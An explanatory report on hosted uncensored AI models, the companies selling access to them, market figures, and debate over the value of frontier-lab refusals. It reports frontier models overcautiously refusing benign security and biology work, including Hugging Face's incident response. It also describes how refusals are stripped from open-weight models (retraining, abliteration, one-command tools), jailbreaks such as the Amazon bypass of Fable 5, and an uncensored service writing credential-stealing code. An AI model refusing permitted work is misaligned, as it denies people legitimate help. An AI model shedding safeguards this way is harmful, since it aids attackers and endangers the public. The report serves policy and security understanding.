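# Hosted uncensored AI models and the marginal value of refusals at frontier labs

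## How models refuse, and what hosting an uncensored model adds

The companies behind the best-known AI chatbots train them to turn down certain requests. ChatGPT and Claude will usually refuse to give a bomb recipe, and they sometimes refuse harmless questions that sound alarming. Other AI models answer such questions because someone has altered them to stop refusing. Anyone with a decent computer can run a small model of this kind at home. Several companies now run larger ones on their own machines and rent out access over the internet to customers who include security researchers, writers of dark fiction, and people who intend harm. How far this undercuts the major labs' refusals depends first on which part of the system produces a refusal and who controls the computer.

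### Refusal training and deployment safeguards

A language model starts out with no tendency to refuse. In its first and longest round of training, it learns to predict enormous quantities of text and picks up much of what the text contains, including material from virology papers. Developers then train it to act as an assistant, which includes *refusal training* to teach it to decline certain requests. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's replies and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the highly rated ones more likely. If raters keep preferring "I can't help with that" to instructions for making nerve gas, the model becomes more likely to refuse. In a variant, other AI models do some of the rating. Developers also test their own models with prompts designed to trick them, and train on the failures.

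Refusal training changes what a model will do with its knowledge of nerve gas, for example, but does not remove that knowledge. A developer who wants the knowledge gone has to keep it out of the training data. OpenAI took this approach with its gpt-oss models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, such filtering can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences that developers add after training. But filtering is expensive and error-prone, and it can damage useful abilities along with dangerous ones, so in practice developers rely heavily on refusal training.

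Users have found many ways to word a forbidden request so that a model trained to refuse it complies, a practice known as jailbreaking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a public contest that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers fix the weaknesses they learn about, but attackers find others.

For this reason the major labs also use *deployment safeguards*, which are protections outside the model such as content classifiers, logging, identity checks and account bans. A classifier is a separate program that reads the user's prompt or the model's reply and flags it if it looks dangerous. A prompt that tricks the model still has to get past the classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that such monitors are now standard for frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time. The paper studies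 cheaper alternatives that inspect the model's internal activity instead of the text. Someone who keeps trying to trick the model may also lose their account. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut accounts down, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) digest of an MIT Technology Review article.

A person using Claude or ChatGPT encounters both layers at once and may not be able to tell which one caused a refusal. Deployment safeguards run on the developer's servers, so they apply only while the developer is running the model. Refusal training is part of the model and is copied with it, but it is no more durable than the safeguards, because anyone with a copy of the model can change it.

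### Open weights

A model's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine what the model produces. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private, and users reach those models through a website, an app or an API (a way for other software to send requests). An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often loosely call these models open source, although most developers who publish weights hold back the training data and code.

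There are good reasons to publish a model's weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model in its own building without sending patient records to anyone, and a university that could never afford to train a large model can study the internals of one. But publication cannot be undone, because the developer cannot find the copies other people have made, let alone delete them. The developer also cannot fix a fault for everyone at once, as the operator of a closed model can, because users can keep running the old version.

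Websites that distribute models can delete their listings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a real obstacle for casual misusers but a weak one for determined people, who can look for a copy elsewhere. Some evidence supports the second point. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the research firm 10a Labs (2026), tracked altered models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. After the firm gathered its data, one prolific distributor's account disappeared from the site along with more than nine hundred repackaged models, but copies remained in circulation.

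No one has shown how to reliably train refusals that survive the publication of a model's weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found signs that it resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that this robustness makes no difference to users who run the model themselves, since they can get around the safeguards however strong they are. Z.ai can still guard the copy on its own servers, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out, but that protection covers only customers who choose to go through Z.ai.

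### Removing refusals, 2023 to 2026

From here on, *uncensored model* means an open-weight model that someone has deliberately changed so that it no longer refuses. 10a Labs distinguishes three broad ways of making one. Retraining continues the model's training on material that teaches it to comply. Weight editing, also called *abliteration* (a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration"), directly alters the weights to suppress the internal patterns that accompany refusal. Merging combines the weights of an uncensored model with those of another model, usually to gain some ability such as better reasoning. A model that seldom refused in the first place does not count as uncensored here, although a customer may get the same result from it.

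Hobbyists made the early uncensored models, and in 2023 they did it by retraining. The software engineer Eric Hartford, for instance, trained versions of Meta's LLaMA on chatbot conversations from which he had removed the refusals. Weight editing became prominent the following year, after Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that, in the chat models they examined, refusing depended on a single identifiable pattern in the model's internal activity. If that is roughly right, it helps explain why weight editing caught on.

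For a while, removing refusals still required someone who understood how a language model works internally. Then, in November 2025, models made with a free tool by the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann began to appear. The tool reduced the process to a single command, and the monthly output of new uncensored models nearly quadrupled, according to 10a Labs' figures. Financial Times journalists tried it in May 2026. In an article that also ran as The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), they reported removing the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Weidmann told them he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He sees a language model as a tool for retrieving information, much like a search engine, and thinks it is unhealthy for a few companies to decide what everyone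 may ask. "There's too much power in AI," he said in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

By then, hobbyists were not the only source of demand. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused plainly benign requests touching on cybersecurity or biology. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026) connects those complaints with a product that Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup, launched on August 31. The startup took GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had announced seventeen days earlier, edited out the refusals, and put the result online as a paid service. A subscription costs $20 a month (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*). The firm says the model's other abilities are unchanged, but it has a commercial interest in that claim.

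The startup had released a model before this one, since Gizmodo calls this one the latest and its name ends in "v2". The new release used a different underlying model, which matters because of what it takes to run a model.

### What hosting changes

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit into the fast memory of the chips that run it, and the amount of memory follows from simple arithmetic:

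memory for the weights ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly publish weights at one or two bytes per parameter. Users can compress them to about half a byte, with some loss of quality.

The weights of a model with 24 billion parameters fill 24 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or 12 gigabytes at half a byte. A good gaming graphics card can hold the smaller version. Venice.ai, one of the commercial sellers, commissioned an uncensored model of this size from Hartford, the creator of the Dolphin models, and volunteers have since repackaged it for home computers dozens of times. It is fairly large for local use. The most common sizes that 10a Labs found were between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which will run on a laptop.

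GLM-5.3 has about thirty times as many parameters, 753 billion according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). Spheron, a company that rents out computing power, estimates that the model needs about 743 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, and recommends eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, each of which sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill a dozen of the largest gaming cards, too many for a home computer. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each step of the computation uses only some of the parameters. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, since all the parameters have to be on hand in case the next step needs them.

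Parameter counts are a rough guide to ability, and a new small model can beat an old large one. Still, the large model in this comparison is a strong one. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged it able to build complete software exploits without human help. (They work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the debate over open models.)

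For years, the weights of very large models were public and people with the right skills could remove their refusals, but hardly any individual could run the result. Hosting solves that problem. An *inference provider* is a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. One set of chips can serve a great many customers, each paying for a small share of the chips' time. Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA "desguardados" como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) notes that a service like Abliteration's spares its customers both the chips and the enormous downloads, and that this also lowers the threshold for would-be abusers. One seller advertises big models "you could never run at home", with no need to open an account.

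A competent engineer could always rent eight data-centre chips, load a model stripped of its refusals onto them and shut everything down afterwards. Governments and well-funded criminal groups can presumably do this without much trouble, so hosting adds little for them. It also adds little for someone who owns a gaming computer and is content with a 24-billion-parameter model. Hosting changes the most for people with neither the skill nor the money to run a large model themselves, who until recently had to choose between a weak model that would answer and a strong one that might refuse.

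People who use a hosted model give up the ability to work offline and the privacy of a model on a home computer, where no one else can see what they type. The hosting company controls access to the weights and can install deployment safeguards. Abliteration told Gizmodo that its models will not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. On its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, it offers business customers tools for setting rules and auditing use, while promising to retain no data by default. A host also has an address, creditors and a bank, unlike a file on someone's hard drive.

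### If someone else will answer

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's defenders first tried to work out what the intruder had done by using frontier models through commercial APIs. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, writes that this failed because the work meant submitting large amounts of real attack material. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) describes the result as a refusal by the commercial model. The defenders then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and continued their analysis without needing to uncensor the model first.

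The refusal here prevented nothing, which was fine because the request was legitimate. But people with illegitimate requests can also turn to another model after a refusal. Michigan Public reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. If a frontier model had refused this person first, they could still have turned to the uncensored one, so the refusal might have prevented nothing.

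A refusal from a frontier lab's model can still have an effect when uncensored models are available elsewhere. Some people give up after a refusal, or never learn that an alternative exists. Others find one, but it gives them a worse answer, or a wrong one they cannot recognise as wrong. A refusal may also delay a determined person by a few days, which matters a good deal in some plots and not at all in others. How often each of these things happens is an empirical question, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for requests for erotica as for requests for help culturing a pathogen.

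## The market for uncensored models and who sells access

When a frontier model refuses a request, the user can download an uncensored model and run it, or pay a company that already runs one. These companies draw on the same public pool of models as hobbyists, and at least one has added to it. The size of the pool does not necessarily mean that many people use the models.

### The supply on Hugging Face

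For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers used 55 search terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and checked everything published by fifteen accounts with a record of removing refusals from models. They found 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted these by type and rejected 30% as irrelevant.

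Of the 12,360 remaining entries, 3,471 were original uncensored models and 8,164 were copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. The rest were 547 merged models and 178 datasets that GPT-5 classed as malicious.

The originals and the copies mostly come from different people. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of them published only one. Copying is far more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies, and the largest alone made 36%. Its owners take requests in public discussion threads, about 3,000 so far, and have automated part of the work. Another of the three belongs to a developer with no special interest in uncensored models, which make up a small part of the account's more than 26,000 models.

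The people who remove refusals work on whatever good models are public. Models of Chinese origin made up 1% of new entries in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of these Chinese models derive from Alibaba's Qwen family. 10a Labs attributes the shift to Qwen's wide use and sees no sign of a preference for Chinese models as such.

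The firm also searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began well before Weidmann's tool multiplied the supply of models, and it coincided with the spread of Ollama, a program that downloads and starts a model with one command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in only 14%. The Dolphin models, which are easy to get through Ollama, power 30% of the applications. Convenience seems to have mattered more to these programmers than a wide choice of models, and hosted services are even more convenient than Ollama.

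The firm classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The malicious category included hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which is broad enough to cover an erotic story generator. The firm had no category for harmless applications, so a document summariser that runs on a Dolphin model counts as ambiguous.

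An AI model did the sorting in a single pass. No person checked the results, and 10a Labs did not measure the error rate. Errors probably matter little for the number of models, because people who remove refusals usually say so in the model's name. Even if one in ten of the 3,471 original models was wrongly included, more than 3,100 would remain. The 25% figure is less reliable because it is much harder to judge a programmer's intentions from a project description. The search also left out private projects and the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee, which lowers the counts.

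### Why other counts differ

Published totals run from 3,471 to more than 15,000, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. Testing every model on the site would have taken far too long, so the researchers used the relationships between models to infer which were uncensored. They started with 1,218 models and 171 datasets that they had already labelled, mapped which models derived from which, and trained a program to spread the labels along those links. For example, an uncensored model that has been retrained on a toxic dataset is very likely still uncensored, even if its description doesn't say so. The researchers then tested a random sample of 84 of the models they had identified. All 84 were uncensored, so the share wrongly identified is unlikely to be much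 above 4%.

Their definition, however, covers any model without adequate safeguards, including models that never had them. The most popular model on their list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has more than 19 million downloads, and its developer released it without safeguards.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) counted 8,608 Hugging Face repositories (pages that hold a model's files) as of 9 September 2025 by searching names and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay". The total includes copies as well as originals, and some of the models found through "roleplay" may still refuse many requests. An online trade catalogue, updated hourly, lists more than 15,000 models and also counts each repackaged version.

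10a Labs's March 2026 count of 12,360 entries is a better comparison for these last two totals than its count of 3,471 originals. The 12,360 figure falls between the 8,608 from September 2025 and the catalogue's running total, roughly as expected if the collection is growing. The definitions differ too much to calculate a growth rate.

Download counts are a closer measure of use. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads across the repositories he studied, and models from five accounts made up 61% of them. But Hugging Face counts a download again each time someone loads the model onto a fresh cloud machine, so the total can overstate the number of users. It also leaves out hosting companies' customers, since a host can download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small mainstream model from Alibaba, had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all the uncensored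 models combined.

### Four kinds of seller

Sellers of access to uncensored models fall roughly into four groups: brands that advertise the lack of refusals, ordinary hosts that carry uncensored models among many others, companion and role-play sites, and criminal resellers. The groups overlap. Venice.ai, for instance, is an openly uncensored brand that also offers role-play characters and resells Claude.

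Most sellers charge either a monthly subscription or a price per *token*, which is a word fragment. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. Customers pay for both the text they send and the text they get back. The Venice prices below come from modelcompare.dev's *venice* (2026), a third-party price list dated 13 August. The price of Abliteration's model comes from a reseller's listing, Routeway's *Abliterated Model Large V2*.

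| Model | Seller | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 Flash Heretic | Venice.ai | $0.07 | $0.40 |
| Venice Uncensored 1.2 | Venice.ai | $0.20 | $0.90 |
| Venice Role Play Uncensored | Venice.ai | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Abliterated Large v2 (from GLM-5.3) | Abliteration.ai, through Routeway | $5.25 | $5.25 |

Even the most expensive of these is cheap for an individual. A thousand-word answer from Abliteration's large model costs less than a cent. Price is unlikely to discourage someone with a few questions, though it might discourage someone who wants to run an automated agent for days.

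### Venice.ai

Venice.ai openly sells access to uncensored models and is the largest such company for which figures exist. Erik Voorhees, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and Jesse Proudman, who had sold a cloud company to IBM, founded it in 2024. The company raised $65 million in July 2026 at a $1 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026). It has about 45 employees.

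Venice's customers get more than 200 models for text, images, video and audio in one app. Many are mainstream, and The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026) reports that they include closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which Venice reaches through those companies' APIs without identifying the customer. Claude presumably refuses a Venice customer much as it refuses anyone else. But the app also offers models that Venice chose because they seldom refuse, so a customer who meets a refusal can switch to one of them and resend the request.

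One of these is the model that Venice commissioned from the Dolphin team, who made it by retraining Mistral-Small-24B, from the French company Mistral, and editing its weights. It went on sale in July 2025, judging by the listing in OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025). Venice puts the model's refusal rate at 2.2%. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many different hosts, used that figure to promote the model in its *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop*, next to refusal rates of 71% for Claude and 64% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. These are advertising figures, and the results depend heavily on which questions the tester asks, but they do show what Venice thinks will attract customers.

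The commissioned model is also available outside Venice's service. 10a Labs counted 73 repackaged versions on Hugging Face and 77 GitHub projects that use either the model or Venice's API. Most are chatbots, coding assistants and security tools, but at least one is a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

Venice also sells a version of GLM 4.7 Flash from which someone removed the refusals with Weidmann's free tool, Heretic. The product has the same name as the tool. A company in this business can pay for a custom model, or it can use a technique that hobbyists developed and charge for the computing.

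Role-play appears to be a large part of what Venice's customers want from its uncensored models. After the first commission, the Dolphin team and Venice made a second model for Venice's character feature, where users talk to invented personalities. The team built it by giving the first model two more rounds of training on text, then a light round of instruction training. Dolphin announced in *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* that the new model had gone live as "the new default model for all Venice users".

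*Pricing*, a copy of Venice's price list on wombatech.pages.dev, shows a free tier with ten text prompts a day, an $18-a-month Pro subscription with unlimited text, and a $68 Pro Plus subscription for heavy users. Developers can pay per token or lock up VVV, Venice's cryptocurrency, to reserve capacity.

Venice markets privacy as heavily as freedom from refusals. The company says it does not log prompts and that conversations stay on the customer's device. It encrypts requests and sends them through an outside proxy, and subscribers can use end-to-end encryption with certain models. Proudman argues that people now ask chatbots about illnesses, lawsuits and their relationships, and that a single breach or subpoena could expose a central store of these conversations. This is a good argument, and many of Venice's customers may have come for privacy and never send a request that ChatGPT would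 refuse. The same design leaves Venice with few records to examine if someone uses the service to plan a crime.

The company told SiliconANGLE that it builds in some safeguards against illegal activity, and conceded that its lighter restrictions raise questions about misuse. It did not list what it blocks. Many of the 200 models come from other developers, so a customer's experience will also depend on the model.

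### Abliteration.ai

Abliteration.ai sells a much smaller range and presents itself mainly as a supplier to businesses. Gizmodo gives its founding year as 2025. The service was online by January 2026, although SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a brief that summarises a TechCrunch report, gives the impression that it opened in September 2026. In March the company was offering a model at about $5 per million tokens on a page titled *abliterated-model*. The version of GLM-5.3 arrived at the end of August, and the press attention came with it.

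The company followed it with a cheaper model on 23 October, Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*. The new model is based on V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It can read images as well as text and take in a million tokens at once, enough for several long books or a large body of code. The underlying model's full name ends in "1017". If that means 17 October, Abliteration removed the refusals and put the model on sale within six days.

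The launch came the same week researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Abliteration recommended the model to "product owners and defenders" who need strong cyber capabilities. Wright points out that attackers might like it for the same reason.

The company's homepage, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists its customers as red teams (people who attack a system with its owner's permission), trust-and-safety departments, machine-learning researchers, makers of synthetic training data, and defence and government contractors. For some of them, refusals by mainstream models are a real problem. A team training a filter to recognise harassment, for example, needs thousands of examples of harassment and can't use a model that refuses to write them. The company's co-founder, who goes by Devon, argues that defenders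 must be able to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible". SC Media reports that some security firms find such models valuable for advanced red-teaming, while others would rather adapt an existing model themselves.

Abliteration markets to customers whose prompts other companies' models refuse. In *Model provider for refusal-heavy workflows*, it invites them to open a free account, try "the prompts that are failing elsewhere" and pay only if they get an answer. The service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so a programmer can redirect existing software in a few minutes by changing the web address, model name and access key.

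The company also appears to have courted a wider public. The search keywords in its homepage's code include "claude refused prompt alternative", which fits the business pitch, but also "unfiltered ai chat" and "no filter ai", which would be of little use to a seller that wanted only corporate security teams. In March, its website also had a menu item for role-play. This evidence does not prove who the customers are.

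The company promises that by default it will not retain prompts or answers, but it keeps token counts, times and error codes for billing. From these it could tell that an account was unusually busy on a particular night, but not what the customer asked about.

The company's Policy Gateway lets business customers set rules for allowing, refusing, rewriting, redacting or escalating each request, and it sends a record to the customer's own logging system. A bank might use it to stop employees from generating abusive messages. The gateway protects customers from their own staff and users, but because customers can set permissive rules or none at all, it does not stop them from harming the public.

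Abliteration probably blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm with a filter outside the model, though it could also have left a few refusals in place. SC Media reports that the company is working on ways to prevent violence but has no robust identity checks yet. Customers can therefore describe themselves as a "red team" without robust verification. According to Wright, when TechCrunch tried the service, it agreed to write code for stealing passwords from Chrome and answered a request about cultivating a dangerous pathogen.

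### Ordinary hosts and routers

Most companies that sell access to open-weight models run GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen and others as the developers published them, and compete for software companies' business on price and speed. They do not advertise the models as uncensored. Any refusals come mostly from the model's own training, and some of these models were never strict. A customer may therefore get an answer to a request that Claude would have declined, even from a company that does not market its models as uncensored.

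Routers own few or no models and forward each request to a host that runs the model the customer has chosen. OpenRouter, the best known, lists Venice's commissioned model beside mainstream ones, at the price Venice charges. When OpenRouter announced the partnership, it offered the model for free, both to programmers and in its chat window. A developer with an OpenRouter account can switch from a model that refuses requests to one that does not by changing a line of text.

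Smaller routers have gone further. Routeway resells Abliteration's large model. AllModels has built a service solely for models with their refusals edited out. Its *Abliterated Model Router* describes the service as "One endpoint for every abliterated model". By October 2026 it offered abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each from several hosts. If one host fails, the router tries another.

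Two months after launching an uncensored GLM-5.3, Abliteration already has competitors. It has no exclusive right to the underlying model, and other people have published their own edited versions. That leaves it reliable hosting and business tools to sell. With several hosts serving near-identical models, competition should push the price towards the cost of computing.

When a customer buys through a router, it is harder to know what data is kept, because at least two companies handle the prompt. OpenRouter promised "no server-side storage or filtering" when it announced the Venice model. That promise is about Venice's servers and doesn't cover what OpenRouter itself keeps, so a customer who cares about privacy has to trust both companies.

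### Companion and role-play sites

Companion sites sell conversations with a character, such as a girlfriend, a vampire or a dungeon master, and customers often don't know which model writes the replies. A model that interrupts a love scene to explain its content policy ruins the product, so operators have a strong reason to choose one that won't.

Lin and colleagues searched seven online directories of AI tools for such sites and identified 188 web applications and the 543 models behind them. They found that 52 of the applications ran on at least one model they classed as uncensored. The uses included erotic role-play and storytelling, uncensored chat, hacking help and malicious code. The directories list services whose operators want publicity, so the sample leaves out those that spread only by word of mouth. The count of 52 also depends on the researchers' broad definition of "uncensored",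 which includes Mistral-7B-v0.1.

Muah.AI, cited as an example of a profitable site, charged $19.99 a month and reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them subscribers. If 14,000 people paid full price, the site would take in about $280,000 a month, which is decent revenue for a small business but far less than Venice's.

Lin and colleagues found that operators were breaching the licences of at least a quarter of the open models behind their applications. A licence that forbids sexual or harmful uses evidently does little to prevent them once the weights are public.

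Operators of these sites differ in what they refuse and what they store. Researchers found some role-play involving the sexual abuse of children. There is little public information about data retention, even though these conversations would be among the most embarrassing for customers if they leaked.

### Criminal resellers

Some sellers openly market AI as a tool for crime. The best known products are WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots that sellers have advertised on underground forums for writing scam emails and malicious code. Most such sellers do not build their own models. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier investigation of 212 malicious services that identified only eight underlying models. A reseller can take a publicly downloadable model, instruct it to act as a hacker, and charge for access.

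Two GitHub projects described by 10a Labs show how little work this takes. A single user maintains a hacking assistant and a malware generator, both built on an old Dolphin model that the user did not alter further. The tools' criminal character comes from the prompts, the interface and the connections to other software. The hacking assistant had 201 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, which is a lot for this field but few for GitHub. Another 110 projects in the study have some connection to the messaging app Telegram, where a bot can offer an uncensored model to people who would never install one.

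Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. Experienced members were teaching newcomers how to build their own substitutes for WormGPT and sharing scripts. This must make business harder for resellers, whose customers can learn to do without them. A count of criminal services for sale would also miss people who learned to build their own.

These sellers' prices and terms can't be reliably compared with those of legal companies. Customers have little reason to trust an anonymous seller's promise to delete their records, and some sellers may take the money without providing access. The sellers' main selling point is that they don't refuse requests.

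### Users, revenue and volume

The best figures for the market are about Venice, and almost all are self-reported. The company reported 3 million users in April 2026 and more than 3.5 million registered users by July. It said it was processing 1.3 trillion tokens a month and had become profitable in the first quarter. The Block wrote that Venice's annualized revenue was "reportedly" more than $70 million, but named no source.

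Registered users include people who tried the free tier once and never came back, but revenue allows a rough estimate of how many pay. Venice takes in $70 million a year, or about $5.8 million a month. If all of that came from the $18 plan, it would have about 324,000 subscribers, or 9% of registered users. The actual number could well be lower, since the company also earns money from the $68 plan and from developers.

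The token figure suggests the same thing. It averages about 370,000 tokens a month per registered user, far more than an occasional visitor would use, so heavy users must account for most of it. Some will be developers running automated software. Others may be role-players. A chat service normally resends the earlier conversation to the model with every new message, so a long romantic role-play uses tokens very quickly.

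These numbers include images, video, mainstream open models, and Claude and ChatGPT bought through Venice, so none of them measures the uncensored part of the business alone. A customer who asks an ordinary model to summarise a contract counts the same as one who asks an uncensored model for something every major lab would refuse.

Venice is tiny compared with the wider market. *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenRouter was handling 137 trillion tokens a week in early September. Venice's July figure comes to about 0.3 trillion a week, roughly 0.2% of that. The article's seven hosts with roots in cryptocurrency together processed about 1.6 trillion a week in October, 7.5 times their January level. But a host with a crypto token may sell no uncensored models, so this is at best a loose indication of growth in the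 part of the industry that Venice comes from.

No comparable figures are available for Abliteration. Routers resell it, which shows that other companies think there is some demand, but listing a model costs a router very little.

The small share of traffic is only mildly reassuring, because token volume, though a good measure of the commercial market, is a poor measure of harm. A writer of erotica may use millions of tokens in a year, while someone with a dangerous question about chemistry may need a few thousand.

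### What the demand is for

No one has surveyed the customers of hosted uncensored models. Stored prompts would be the easiest way to learn how customers use the models, but some sellers promise not to keep them. There is even less evidence of how people use models that run on home computers. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WYSU (2026) that anyone can download a state-of-the-art model and "use it for great things and terrible things". The share of each kind of use has to be estimated from indirect evidence.

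The closest thing to a breakdown is a count of the 1,643 GitHub applications by function. General-purpose chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document-processing software made up 16% each. Only 92, or just under 6%, were specifically for sexual role-play or storytelling, and nine were dedicated malware generators.

The applications that 10a Labs classed as malicious, 25% of the total, span these categories. Even if they included all 257 security tools and all nine malware generators, another 145 would have to come from other categories, such as the chatbots. The real number from other categories is probably higher, since many security tools are as useful to a paid tester as to a thief. The 25% is a share of applications, classed by apparent purpose, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of users are criminals. Most of the applications have hardly any following, and all of them together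 had about 11,600 stars, an average of seven each.

The 6% figure from GitHub almost certainly understates erotica's share of use. People who want a hacking tool often write code and share it, while most people who want a flirtatious chatbot just pay for a website. A general-purpose chatbot can also be used for role-play even if its project description doesn't mention it.

Commercial evidence also suggests that customers want uncensored models for role-play, including erotic role-play. Venice made a role-play model its default, Muah.AI built a subscription business on erotic companionship, and even Abliteration's website once had a role-play section. Lin and colleagues named erotic role-play as one of the three main uses on underground forums, along with writing malicious code and hacking. Customers of legal sites presumably want uncensored models for erotic role-play at least as much as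 people on crime forums do.

On this evidence, sexual role-play is probably the largest use that distinguishes hosted uncensored models from ordinary ones, at least among consumers. Among businesses, the largest is probably security work, since Abliteration focuses its marketing on it and it is tied with document processing as the most common specialised purpose on GitHub. There isn't enough evidence to estimate a percentage for either.

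The share of customers who are criminals is even harder to estimate, because a criminal and a security tester can buy the same product, give the same job description and send the same request. Dedicated tools and forum listings show that some criminals want these models, but not whether they make up one customer in a hundred or one in ten. Many other customers may want nothing that a frontier model would refuse, only a cheap chatbot that keeps no record of what they ask.

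## The main views of what frontier refusals are worth

Companies such as Abliteration advertise to people whose prompts a frontier model has just refused. Security writers, lab executives and terrorism researchers know about these sellers but disagree about how much a refusal from Claude or ChatGPT achieves. Some think users mostly take the request to another model. Others think a refusal gives defenders time, or stops the many people who won't look for another tool. Still others think it does more harm than good because it drives honest customers away. Several people hold two of these views at once, or hold one about hacking and another about biology.

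### The same help is for sale

The displacement view holds that a refusal changes little except which model answers, so the harm happens anyway. It assumes that a person who wants help with something harmful can find a model that will give it, that this model is good enough for the purpose, and that the person will bother to switch.

Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that "straightforward, workaday hacking does not require frontier models anymore" and calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The research firm OALABS obtained the man's working files. He was not an expert, and he typed vague instructions while Claude found the exposed services, wrote the exploit code and collected the data.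 Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally.

Uren cites no test in which Qwen repeated the attacks. He also says that open-weight models mainly speed up expert users and can't yet run whole campaigns by themselves, which is hard to reconcile with his claim about a hacker who was not an expert. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, doesn't distinguish between experts and other users. He told a conference in November that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

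Some of the best evidence for displacement comes from a frontier lab. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every weaker model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic now wants the industry to judge jailbreaks partly by how much they let a user do beyond what existing tools allow.

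Anthropic was defending its product and had an interest in making the output look ordinary. But if, by its reasoning, getting this answer out of Fable 5 gave an attacker nothing new, then blocking it prevents nothing, a conclusion the company did not draw. Anthropic still blocked it with a new classifier that stops the technique more than 99% of the time and also flags more harmless coding work.

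People who accept the displacement view usually want labs to refuse less. The investor David Sacks sees "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models will do. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, quotes this remark approvingly in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*.

### Refusals buy time

One view is that a refusal can be worth something even if it works for only a few months. The strongest models are closed, and open-weight models reach the same level later. In the meantime, the labs that make the closed models can refuse dangerous requests from the public while giving the same abilities to vetted defenders. If the defenders find and fix enough weaknesses before attackers get an equally good model, that model will be less useful to the attackers.

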